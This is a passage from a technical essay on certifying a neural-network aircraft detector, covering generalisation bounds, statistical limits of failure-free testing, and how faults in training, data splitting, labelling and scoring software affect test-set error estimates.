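Validation data fall between the other two kinds. They are not used to set the weights, but they are used to choose between finished models, so the formula for $k$ models applies, with $k$ equal to the number compared. With 20,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.0096 for one model, 0.0144 for the best of 100 and 0.021 for the best of a million. It grows slowly because it depends on $k$ only through its logarithm.

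| Data | Part they played in producing the model | What the bound must cover | Margin with 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Set the weights | Every model in the class | None of any use for a large network |
| Validation | Picked one of 100 finished models | 100 models | 0.0144 |
| Test | None | One model | 0.0096 |

The correction for 100 models assumes that the team chose all of them before looking at the validation results. In practice, engineers look at one result and then decide what to train next. Suppose they learn only whether each new model beats the best so far. Over 100 rounds, there are about $2^{100}$ models that they might have trained, and the bound has to cover all of them, which raises the margin to 0.043. If the engineers also study individual mistakes, even that margin is too small. Cima and colleagues' rule that only the number of cycles counts applies only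 "assuming a classical process", so a team that relies on it needs a record of how it used each result.

For the direct route, Cima and colleagues would let the team measure the error on "one or several of the datasets", and they write the result as an in-sample error. An error measured on the training tiles shows only how the aircraft's computer handles those tiles. For a large network, only the error on the test tiles gives a usable limit on the error for new tiles.

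Kaindl and Kramer propose that a team determine a bound and, until it is good enough, collect more data and train again. They warn that adding hand-picked hard cases may give the training data a different distribution from the test data. Repeating the procedure also weakens the stated confidence. With a new test set each time and 95 per cent confidence in each round, the chance of at least one misleading result in ten rounds can reach 40 per cent. A team that plans for ten rounds can offset this by using 99.5 per cent confidence in each, which widens the margin for 20,000 examples only from 0.0096 to 0.0122.

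### Bounds that favour simple models

Much recent theory tries to extract a tighter limit from the training data by treating some models as more plausible than others. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") start with a prior $P$, a set of probabilities over the models in the class that the team fixes before seeing the data. Training leads to a second set of probabilities $Q$, the posterior. In one standard form, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$ at once,

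$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[E_{\text{out}}(h)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[E(h,D)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. A model that was plausible from the start costs little, and one that the prior considered absurd costs a great deal. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) spells out the consequence for premise 1: the procedure that selects the model is "unconstrained". Faulty gradient code leaves this bound intact as well.

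The formula limits the average error of models drawn at random from $Q$, whereas an aircraft carries a single model with frozen weights. Compression gives a limit for one model. If a file of $b$ bits is enough to reconstruct it, the team can assign it a prior probability of $2^{-b}$, and the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The team must fix the file format in advance but may compress the model in any way. For a million weights of 8 bits each, a gap of 0.01 requires about 28 billion examples, which is about a thousandth of what the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound required but still far too many. With a million examples, a team would have to compress the network to about 3.6 kilobytes for a gap of 0.1, and to 35 bytes for a gap of 0.01. Cima and colleagues expect simpler models to help, and by this formula quantising from 32 bits to 8 cuts the required data to a quarter.

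A bound is vacuous if it is true of any model, for example that the error is at most 100 per cent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the attempts to find non-vacuous bounds. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained one for a small network with random weights that read handwritten digits. Later work used compression to obtain them for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million labelled photographs. By 2022, a refined compression method had shown that the error of one such network, MobileViT, was at most 40.9 per cent. That is an impressive result for a task with a thousand categories, but testing the same network on 50,000 photographs not used in developing it would determine its error to within 0.6 of a percentage point.

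Most of the latest results concern language models. According to the same 2025 paper, the bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 covers a version quantised to 2-bit weights, not the original. That limit would matter less to a team whose aircraft runs the quantised version. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds and many PAC-Bayes bounds are often vacuous for the amount of data available, and looks for better priors for optimising prompts, the text that instructs a language model.

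*Requential Coding* (2026) compressed language models using training data that the models generate themselves. With the amount of real text fixed at two billion tokens (words or parts of words), its bound became tighter as the models grew. The previous best method, which compresses by quantising weights to 4 bits, was competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. For the reinforcement-learning bounds, the team compresses only the change in the weights since an earlier version of the model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* uses a simplified stand-in for the model. Its bound depends on how many concepts from a fixed pool the stand-in uses, and adds the measured loss from replacing the model with the stand-in.

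Some of the gains come from better formulas. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), on models that grade other models' answers, uses a bound with an adjustable parameter. The team can choose the parameter's best value after seeing the data without adding a penalty to the bound. Earlier compression bounds for language models did not allow this.

This progress helps explain why large networks work at all on new data, but it is less useful for the detector. A team that can collect fresh labelled tiles can use them to get a much tighter limit, with a one-line formula and no assumption about the model class. Uniform bounds are useful mainly when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

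### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned MLEAP to find out, among other things, whether such bounds are usable in aviation. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis did the work over two years, and EASA's report presents their opinions, not the agency's. They selected several generalisation bounds, tried them on small models and datasets, and then applied them to three aviation tasks. The first was transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10 per cent of words wrong. The second was finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. The third was using a network to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

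For moderately sized networks, some bounds gave precise limits on the generalisation gap, but for deep networks the results were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently depending on the network's architecture, so a team can't assume that a method which works for one model will work for the next. According to the consortium's literature survey, some complexity measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on them tends to do worse on new data. Kaindl and Kramer had hoped that bounds might at least help to rank candidate models, but they cite a large comparison in which many measures of this kind failed to predict performance, while measures based on perturbing the weights did best.

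The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios and careful error analysis. It also asks what 95 per cent accuracy means for safety if nobody knows which inputs make up the 5 per cent that are handled wrongly.

The test-set bound also limits what can be claimed from the damage-inspection data. The dent collection had 522 test photographs. If each counts as one right-or-wrong answer, the exact calculation supports an error rate below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence only if the model makes at most 17 mistakes, or 3.3 per cent. The lightning collection had three test photographs, so even a model that got all three right could have a true error rate of 63 per cent. The consortium enlarged that collection with altered copies of existing pictures, but these are not independent tests because they show the same few strikes.

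### How low a failure rate testing can show

If a system passes every test, the exact calculation becomes very simple. A system that fails with probability $p$ on each independent test passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent limit is the value of $p$ at which this equals 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 3/n rule, which gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality when testing finds no failures. The table compares the two at 95 per cent confidence and shows how long the detector's aircraft computer would take to run the failure-free tests at 324 tiles a second.

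| Limit to establish | Failure-free tests needed | Running time | Tests needed under one-sided Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 second | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9 seconds | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2.6 hours | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 107 days | $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ |

A single failure during testing raises the upper limit on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so a team aiming for $10^{-9}$ would need about 4.7 billion tests. A detector that gets 3 per cent of tiles wrong will almost certainly fail within the first few hundred. Testing on more data would give a more precise estimate of that error rate but would not reduce it.

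The running times look almost manageable, but the tiles also have to be labelled. At ten seconds each, labelling three billion tiles would take one person about 950 years without a break. The labels would also have to be nearly perfect. If one label in 10,000 were wrong, 300,000 tiles would be mislabelled, and nobody could tell from the test whether the detector's failure rate was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the same point about conventional software. They note that fast computers now allow very long simulated tests, so the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides which answers are right, can be trusted completely.

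Requirements for conventional systems usually limit failures per hour, and these limits are even harder to demonstrate. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil transport aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. By the 3/n rule, a thousand aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340 years without a failure to support it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar result by another method. They consider a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

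Butler and Finelli also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and repair during testing. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement corresponds to about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

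The other shortcut is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that rarely receives an input. If a program gets one a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The shortcut doesn't suit a flight-control system, which receives ten or more inputs a second, or the detector, which processes 324 tiles a second. If any single wrong tile could cause a catastrophe, a limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophes per hour would mean an error rate below $10^{-15}$ per tile.

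Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why repair and retesting bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining faults cause failures more and more rarely. After 40 failures in tests of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that "no solution exists, at present" for validating ultra-high dependability requirements in complex software. They don't regard the requirements as absurd, though. If a critical system fails at a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance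 of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Others accept the limit. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that prior testing can show that the unsafe failure rate is below some bound, but that in practice this bound is not low enough for systems like avionics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

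In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini find their basic message still valid, but object to readers who thought they had claimed a universal limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. For the detector, the direct route can support a claimed error rate of a few per cent, or perhaps one in a thousand or less with many independent tiles and very good labels. Premise 5 then holds only if the tracker and the other equipment reduce the resulting hazards by a large factor, which the team has to justify separately.

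### Adding evidence from before the tests

The 3/n rule treats a program that experts have developed and checked for years in the same way as one of unknown origin. Bayesian inference can take the difference into account. An assessor expresses their belief about the failure probability $p$ before the tests as a prior distribution, which the test results then update. However, hardly any assessor can honestly state a complete distribution. Zhao, Banks and colleagues warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that a conventional "neutral" prior adds assumptions that nobody has justified, and that the result may be dangerously optimistic. One such prior, the Jeffreys prior, uses no extra evidence but lowers the 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ after $n$ failure-free tests from $3/n$ to about $1.9/n$.

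An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference needs to state only partial knowledge, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that $p$ is at most one in 10,000". According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the method then reports the most pessimistic result across all prior distributions that fit the statement. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the difficulty of eliciting a full prior as one reason for developing the method.

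A simple case shows the calculation. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that $p \le \varepsilon$, the requirement is $p \le r$ with $r$ larger than $\varepsilon$, and the system has passed $n$ independent tests. The most pessimistic prior puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, where a good system is most likely to fail a test. It puts the rest just above $r$, where an unacceptable system is most likely to slip through. Bayes' rule then gives

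$$P(p \le r \mid n \text{ passes}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-r)^n}.$$

With $\theta$ at 90 per cent, $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000 and $r$ at one in 1,000, about 830 failure-free tests are enough for 95 per cent confidence, compared with 2,995 under the 3/n rule.

The method can't turn weak prior evidence into a strong claim. If the assessor's statement concerns one failure in 10,000 and the requirement is one in a billion, the most pessimistic prior puts all its probability on failure rates above the requirement, and no number of passed tests changes the answer. To support a claim about $10^{-9}$, the assessor needs prior confidence that the software meets that level or is perfect ($p = 0$). With 90 per cent prior confidence in perfection, about 750 million failure-free tests give 95 per cent confidence in $10^{-9}$. With 50 per cent,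 the number is 2.9 billion, barely fewer than the 3/n rule requires. With 95 per cent, the assessor needs no tests, because the prior confidence already meets the target.

Assessors get better results from the more modest question of whether the system will get through its next period of use without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case answers to such questions. In the simplest case, a system has passed $n$ tests and the assessor had prior confidence $\theta$ that it was perfect. The probability that it passes another $n$ is then at least $2\sqrt{\theta}/(1+\sqrt{\theta})$, which for any $n$ is 97 per cent when $\theta = 0.9$ and 83 per cent when $\theta = 0.5$. An operator could therefore begin with restricted use and extend it as the record grows, which is how Zhao and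 colleagues expect the method to work in practice.

Zhao and colleagues apply this reasoning to neural networks. If every mistake counts as 1, the out-of-sample error is the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, so the theory for conventional software carries over, including its assumption that operating conditions stay constant. They divide the error into three parts. The estimation error arises because training didn't find the best weights for the chosen structure, and the approximation error because even those weights fall short of the best possible classifier. The Bayes error remains even for a perfect classifier, for example because two people label the same distant speck differently. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical networks should aim to bring the first two to zero, and that evidence from development could give an assessor some confidence that the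 developers had succeeded.

This is hard to believe for a detector that has just made 60 mistakes in 2,000 tiles. Zhao himself co-wrote *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), in which he and his colleagues say that a perfect machine-learning model of a real-world task seems unlikely because "the failures are too easy to find". They still favour statistical guarantees over formal proofs of the network, because current proof methods cannot handle its size. Without the possibility of perfection, conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of tests the detector needs by only a few times at moderate failure rates, as in the example with 830 tests.

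Zhao and colleagues base the prior confidence on how developers collected the data, built and trained the network, and verified it afterwards. An assessor who gives credit for careful training must therefore know that the training software did what the developers believe it did. The test-set bound doesn't require this knowledge, but it also gives no credit for careful training.

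## Which faults in the learning software the argument tolerates

Training, whether careful or faulty, affects the test-set bound only through the mistakes the detector makes on the test tiles. This holds only if premise 2 is true, meaning that the team kept the datasets apart and computed the error correctly. Learning software does both, so some of its faults can make the measurement invalid.

On $n$ test tiles, the scoring program reports

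$$\tilde E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde m\big(\hat f(x_i),\, \tilde y_i\big),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the label as the program read it and $\tilde m$ is the scoring rule as somebody coded it. The bound applies to this number on three conditions: the model $\hat f$ does not depend on the test tiles, the program reads each label as the annotator meant it, and the code computes the intended rule. A fault that only changes $\hat f$ leaves all three intact.

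| Fault | Example | Reported error | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fault | Wrong gradient, frozen weights, flipped bit | Rises if the model gets worse | Holds |
| Leak | Test tiles among the training tiles | Too low | Fails |
| Shared fault | Training and scoring misread the labels in the same way | Usually too low | Holds only for the misread labels |
| Scoring fault | Missed drones count as correct answers | Too low or too high | Fails if the error is too low |

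For the generalisation argument, the component that contains a fault matters less than whether the fault affects the measurement. Published studies, however, usually sort faults by component. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors, which spoil training without stopping it. User code and frameworks accounted for 32 per cent each, mathematical operations and hardware for 12 per cent each, and compilers for 8 per cent. The compiler share may be too low, since *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that earlier research concentrated on user code and libraries.

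### Faults that only produce a worse model

Suppose a random number generator fills in all the detector's weights, so that no training takes place at all. The safety assessment allows an error rate of 5 per cent, and the team wants 99 per cent confidence. With 2,000 fresh test tiles, the exact calculation then permits at most 77 mistakes. A network that scatters rectangles at random fails immediately. More generally, any detector with a true error rate above 5 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing, whether its weights came from correct code, faulty code or a random number generator. (The team may not try thousands of random networks on the same tiles until one passes, for the same reason that it may not reuse validation data freely.)

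However, a network that never draws a rectangle might pass. If only 60 of the 2,000 tiles contain an aircraft, this network gets 60 tiles wrong, as many as the quantised detector in the earlier example. The bound is still true, but the metric is useless. A team would notice the problem if it also counted mistakes separately on the tiles with aircraft, because the network would miss all 60. The argument can therefore tolerate a training fault only if the metric reflects the harm the fault does, which is part of premise 4.

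Many real faults are less extreme. In October 2024, Daniel and Michael's *Bugs in LLM Training* publicised an error in gradient accumulation, a technique for training with large batches on a GPU with little memory. The software processes a batch in several parts and adds up the gradients before changing the weights. As *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) explains, four parts of 8 examples should give exactly the same result as one batch of 32. The results differed when the examples were texts of different lengths, because the software averaged the loss within each part and then averaged those averages.

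If one text has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average over all 100 tokens is $(10 \times 3 + 90 \times 1)/100 = 1.2$. The average of the two averages is 2, because each token in the short text counts five times as much as it should. Daniel and Michael, whose company Unsloth supplied a fix, called the problem universal. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed a day later that losses in its own training software did not match when users switched gradient accumulation on and off. The detector's training could have the same fault if its loss were averaged over aircraft, since tiles contain different numbers of them. Training would then optimise the weights for a slightly wrong objective, and results on the test tiles would show how much this mattered.

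Ordinary rounding can freeze weights. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that checks the training of large language models. In one run, the software stored the weights in the 16-bit format bf16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. A bf16 weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 0.000005 is lost to rounding. Of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed, 92 per cent kept their old value, and the loss looked normal.

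Across three frameworks and five models, Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed checks for stable training. One framework swapped the rows and columns of some of a model's weight matrices when loading them. The matrices were square, so no check of their dimensions failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then fell during training. *TTrace* (2025) describes a faulty program whose loss stayed close to that of the correct one for many steps. A smoothly falling loss, which Cima and colleagues suggest as a sanity check, is therefore weak evidence that the training software works.

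Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent training errors and compared their own tool, TrainCheck, with detectors that look for spikes, stalled progress and anomalies in the loss and accuracy. TrainCheck checks rules that should hold throughout training, such as that copies of the same weights remain equal. It caught 18 of the errors within one training step. The other detectors together caught two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely.

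A final test, unlike these tools, does not have to find a training fault, only to measure the model that the fault left behind.

Hardware can also corrupt training through silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to it. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report both figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's health tests and trained identical models on these and on healthy machines, using software that made every healthy machine compute exactly the same result.

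In the worst case, the corruption changed the gradient by 5.1 per cent of its size. During training from scratch, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones while the loss remained nearly identical. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing language model further on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The model trained on the healthy machine answered 90.79 per cent of the test questions correctly. Shuffling the training data differently on healthy hardware changed 6.7 per cent of the answers, and most faulty machines changed fewer. But on one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the resulting model got every test answer wrong.

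The generalisation argument predicts this pattern. Most of the faulty machines produced models that performed about as well as the correct one, and a test would rightly have accepted them. The ruined model would have failed on the first few questions. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) report a similar range of effects, from harmless numerical noise to lasting divergence, in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They were able to limit the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step.

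A training fault may still affect where the team should take its measurement. In 2022, Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split most layers across several GPUs and kept full copies of the remaining small layers on each. A bug applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, to these small layers on the first GPU only, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice.

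The copies have to be merged into a single set of weights when training ends. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and found that merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000. A team that measured the model before merging would have a bound for a different model from the one it delivered. On the direct route, the team measures the merged model, so the measurement includes the damage.

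Training faults can delay development even when they don't weaken the argument. A failed test may mean repeating months of training, and Wen and colleagues cite one production platform where engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a serious failure. Developers therefore have good reasons to look for these faults, but an assessor doesn't need proof that they found them all. The argument applies only if the faults are accidental, so it doesn't cover a malicious trainer.

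### Faults that let test data into training

Suppose a faulty data loader copies 5,000 of the team's 10,000 test tiles, with their labels, into the training data. The detector memorises them, as large networks can, and its true error rate on new tiles is 5 per cent. It makes no mistakes on the memorised half and about 250 on the other half, so the measured error rate is 2.5 per cent. The one-sided Hoeffding bound adds 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, so the team reports an upper limit of 3.7 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent.

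If a share $\ell$ of the test tiles leaked into the training set and the detector memorised every leaked tile, the expected measured error is $(1-\ell)E_{\text{out}}$. The following figures assume 10,000 test tiles and a true error $E_{\text{out}}$ of 5 per cent.

| Share of test tiles leaked | Expected measured error | Limit from Hoeffding | Limit from the exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
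| 7% | 4.65% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 3.75% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

With the exact calculation, leaking 7 per cent of the test tiles is enough to put the limit below the true error about half the time, rather than the intended 5 per cent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit, so about a quarter of the tiles must leak to have the same effect. A larger test set makes the problem worse, because it reduces uncertainty about the error rate on the partly leaked test set rather than the true error. With a million tiles and half of them leaked, the Hoeffding limit falls to 2.6 per cent.

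Training software can go wrong in how it sets random seeds, the starting values from which a program generates its random numbers. The software often crops or flips each picture at random to add variety, and several worker processes do this in parallel. PyTorch gives each worker its own seed, but its documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed*, warns that other libraries may give all workers the same one. The workers then apply the same sequence of crops to different pictures. Jiang and colleagues reproduced an error with the same cause, in which workers fetched identical data. The detector sees less variety than its developers intended and probably performs worse, but the argument tolerates this training fault because no test tile has entered the training data.

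A seed can do far more damage in the code that splits the data. Suppose the training script picks 80 per cent of the tiles at random for training, and the scoring script repeats the random split to find the remaining 20 per cent. If the scripts use different seeds, on average 80 per cent of the test tiles will also be in the training data. A detector with a true error rate of 5 per cent will then appear to have an error rate of about 1 per cent, if it makes no errors on the tiles it was trained on.

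Even a correct program can leak information from the training data into the test data if it splits the pictures from a video at random, because neighbouring pictures are nearly identical. If it assigns each picture to training with a probability of 80 per cent, 96 per cent of the test pictures have at least one of their two neighbours in the training data. No two files are the same, so a search for duplicates does not detect the leak. Taking the training and test pictures from separate flights, as Gariel and colleagues ask, avoids it.

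In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) compiled leakage errors that other researchers had already reported, affecting a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. These cases show that specialists can miss leakage even when their results depend on a clean test set, though the count doesn't measure how often leakage occurs.

A team that discovers that test tiles leaked into training can sometimes still correct the measured error. If it knows which 5,000 tiles leaked, it can discard them and use the 250 mistakes on the other 5,000, which give an exact upper limit of 5.5 per cent on the error rate. If it knows only that at most 500 tiles leaked, and that they were a random selection, it can assume that all 250 mistakes were on the remaining 9,500. This raises the measured error only from 2.5 to 2.6 per cent. Both corrections require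 a reliable record of the tiles used in training.

### Faults that training and scoring share

Label files usually store categories as numbers, and a program called a decoder turns them back into names and rectangles. Suppose the decoder swaps the numbers for helicopters and drones. During training, the detector learns to label helicopters as drones and drones as helicopters. The scoring program uses the same decoder, so it counts these answers as correct. If 500 of the 2,000 test tiles contain a helicopter or a drone, a detector with a reported error of 3 per cent would actually be wrong on about 27 per cent of tiles.

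Somebody would probably notice swapped names as soon as they looked at the detector's output. It is harder to notice a decoder that discards every rectangle less than 10 pixels wide, perhaps because its programmer thought such rectangles were labelling errors. Training then teaches the detector to ignore distant aircraft, and the scoring program marks it correct when it does. If 160 of the 2,000 test tiles contain only distant aircraft and the detector ignores them all, the true error is 11 per cent instead of the reported 3.

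Running the test on the aircraft's own computer would not reveal either fault, because the scoring program would still compare the rectangles with misread labels. But it may reveal shared faults in the pictures. For example, the learning software might swap the red and blue channels when it loads a picture, while the aircraft's camera software leaves them in the right order. If the team tests the aircraft's computer on tiles prepared by the learning software, the colours match those in training and the detector scores well. In flight, the detector would receive pictures with red and blue the other way round from training. The test reveals this fault only if it starts from the camera's raw pictures and uses the aircraft's own software to mask, normalise and cut them.

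Shared faults are hard to document because they do not affect the score. Wen and colleagues report some faults that are similar. Training a language model on conversations requires a mask that marks which tokens the model should learn to produce. For one model, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned to stop. An evaluation that computed the loss with the same mask would have left out the same token. Wen and colleagues found 12 problems of this general kind, 11 of them silent, in which the training software formatted or masked text differently from the model's official release.

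Comparing two runs doesn't help if both contain the fault. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which comparing CPU and GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. They therefore compare each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. They acknowledge that their gradient check cannot find a bug in the reference implementation if the framework runs the same code.

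The detector's developers could apply the same principle to the labels. A second engineer would write another decoder, working only from the description of the file format, and the team would compare the two decoders' output on every label. This would catch a programming mistake, but not an error that arose because both engineers misread an ambiguous description in the same way. The team can also draw the decoded rectangles on 300 randomly chosen pictures and have somebody inspect them. If all 300 are right, then by the 3/n rule at most about 1 per cent of pictures have wrongly decoded labels, at 95 per cent confidence.

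A shared fault can be in the annotation instructions rather than in a program. If annotators follow instructions to skip aircraft they can barely see, every dataset has the same omission, and even a perfect decoder reproduces it.

### Faults in the scoring program

A scoring fault changes what the team believes about the detector, but not the detector itself. Counting too many mistakes is wasteful but safe, because the team may reject a good detector or spend time improving it, whereas counting too few invalidates the bound.

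The gradient-accumulation error in the training loss would only change the weights, but the same faulty averaging would be serious in a scoring program. Suppose the program scores 1,800 tiles from one flight and 200 from another, with 58 mistakes on the first flight and 2 on the second. The correct error rate is 60 in 2,000, or 3.0 per cent. If the program averages the two flights' error rates of 3.2 and 1.0 per cent, it reports 2.1 per cent, and the upper limit at 99 per cent confidence drops from 4.0 to about 3.0 per cent.

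Jiang and colleagues also reproduced an error in which a program that prepared images for the Pixtral model returned only the first item of each batch, so training skipped most of the data. A scoring program with the same fault could do similar damage. With batches of eight, it would score only 1,250 of 10,000 test tiles. A team that still used $n = 10{,}000$ in the formula would add a Hoeffding margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, instead of the correct 3.5.

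Scoring also needs a rule for when a rectangle is close enough to the label. A common rule divides the area the two rectangles share by the total area they cover, and accepts a result of at least 0.5. For a distant aircraft 5 pixels wide and 5 high, a rectangle of the right size but 2 pixels too far left shares 15 pixels with the label. The two cover 35 pixels in total, so the result is 0.43 and the answer is wrong. If a fault in the program makes both rectangles one pixel too wide and too high, the areas become 24 and 48, the result is 0.5, and the answer counts as right. The fault hardly matters for an aircraft 100 pixels wide, so tests with large rectangles would probably miss it.

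Two of the 20 errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced concerned evaluation directly. In one, several models kept dropout on during evaluation, which randomly disabled parts of the network and made the results change from run to run. In the other, a type of layer set up some of its weights only during a training pass, so evaluating the model before any training gave very misleading results. With either fault, the team evaluates a different function from the one it intends to use.

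A team can test a scoring program more thoroughly than a detector because it can construct inputs with known answers. If the team submits the labels themselves as the detector's answers, the program should report no mistakes, and if the team then spoils 100 of those answers, it should report exactly 100. Wen and colleagues do something similar in checks where a tolerance could hide a fault. They insert a known fault into a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it catches that fault. The team can also score a network with random weights. If the network does well, something is wrong with the scoring. None of these tests would reveal a fault in a label decoder that training and scoring share, because the labels would be misread in the same way each time.

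### What still has to be trusted

Premise 2 still depends on four jobs: keeping the test data separate, producing and reading the labels, computing the metric, and keeping records.

To check that the test and training data are separate, a program can compute a fingerprint of every picture and confirm that no test fingerprint appears in the training set. It can also confirm that the two sets have no flight in common, so that neighbouring pictures are not split between them. Neither check is reliable if the training software can read files that are missing from the list. A team can avoid this problem by storing the test pictures where the training machines cannot access them. In *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019) distinguish the test data that developers use from separate "verification data", which others may use for assurance independently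 of the development team. They offered their guidance as a draft for discussion, developed from theory and not yet tried in practice.

Independent testing can solve several problems at once. Suppose an outside organisation collects its own pictures on its own flights, labels them, writes its own decoder and scoring program, and receives only the finished inference model from the developers. The developers' data loader cannot leak these pictures because it never had access to them, and the outside organisation's programs contain none of the developers' code. The two organisations can still make the same mistake, for example if both skip distant aircraft because they follow the same labelling guide. The guide and the definition of the metric therefore need a separate review by people who understand the hazard.

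A correctness proof is realistic for much of the remaining software. For example, the rule for comparing two rectangles and the formula for the average error each fit on one line. But the scoring program also depends on an operating system, a programming language and a library that opens image files. Running an independently written second version on a different type of computer and comparing the scores tile by tile would catch many faults in these and in the hardware. Labelling depends on human judgement, so it can't be proved correct. Having two people label the same pictures independently shows where they disagree, but not where they make the same mistake.

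The team must record every evaluation on the test data, because the margin depends on how many models it compared. It must also record the versions of the labels and of the scoring program, and recompute the earlier results if it later corrects either. Wen and colleagues recompute results in this way for their own checks. They fix the rules for each version of their system, and a new version re-evaluates the stored records. The team also needs a fingerprint of the measured inference model to confirm that the aircraft carries exactly the same file.

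## Whether the machine in service runs what was measured

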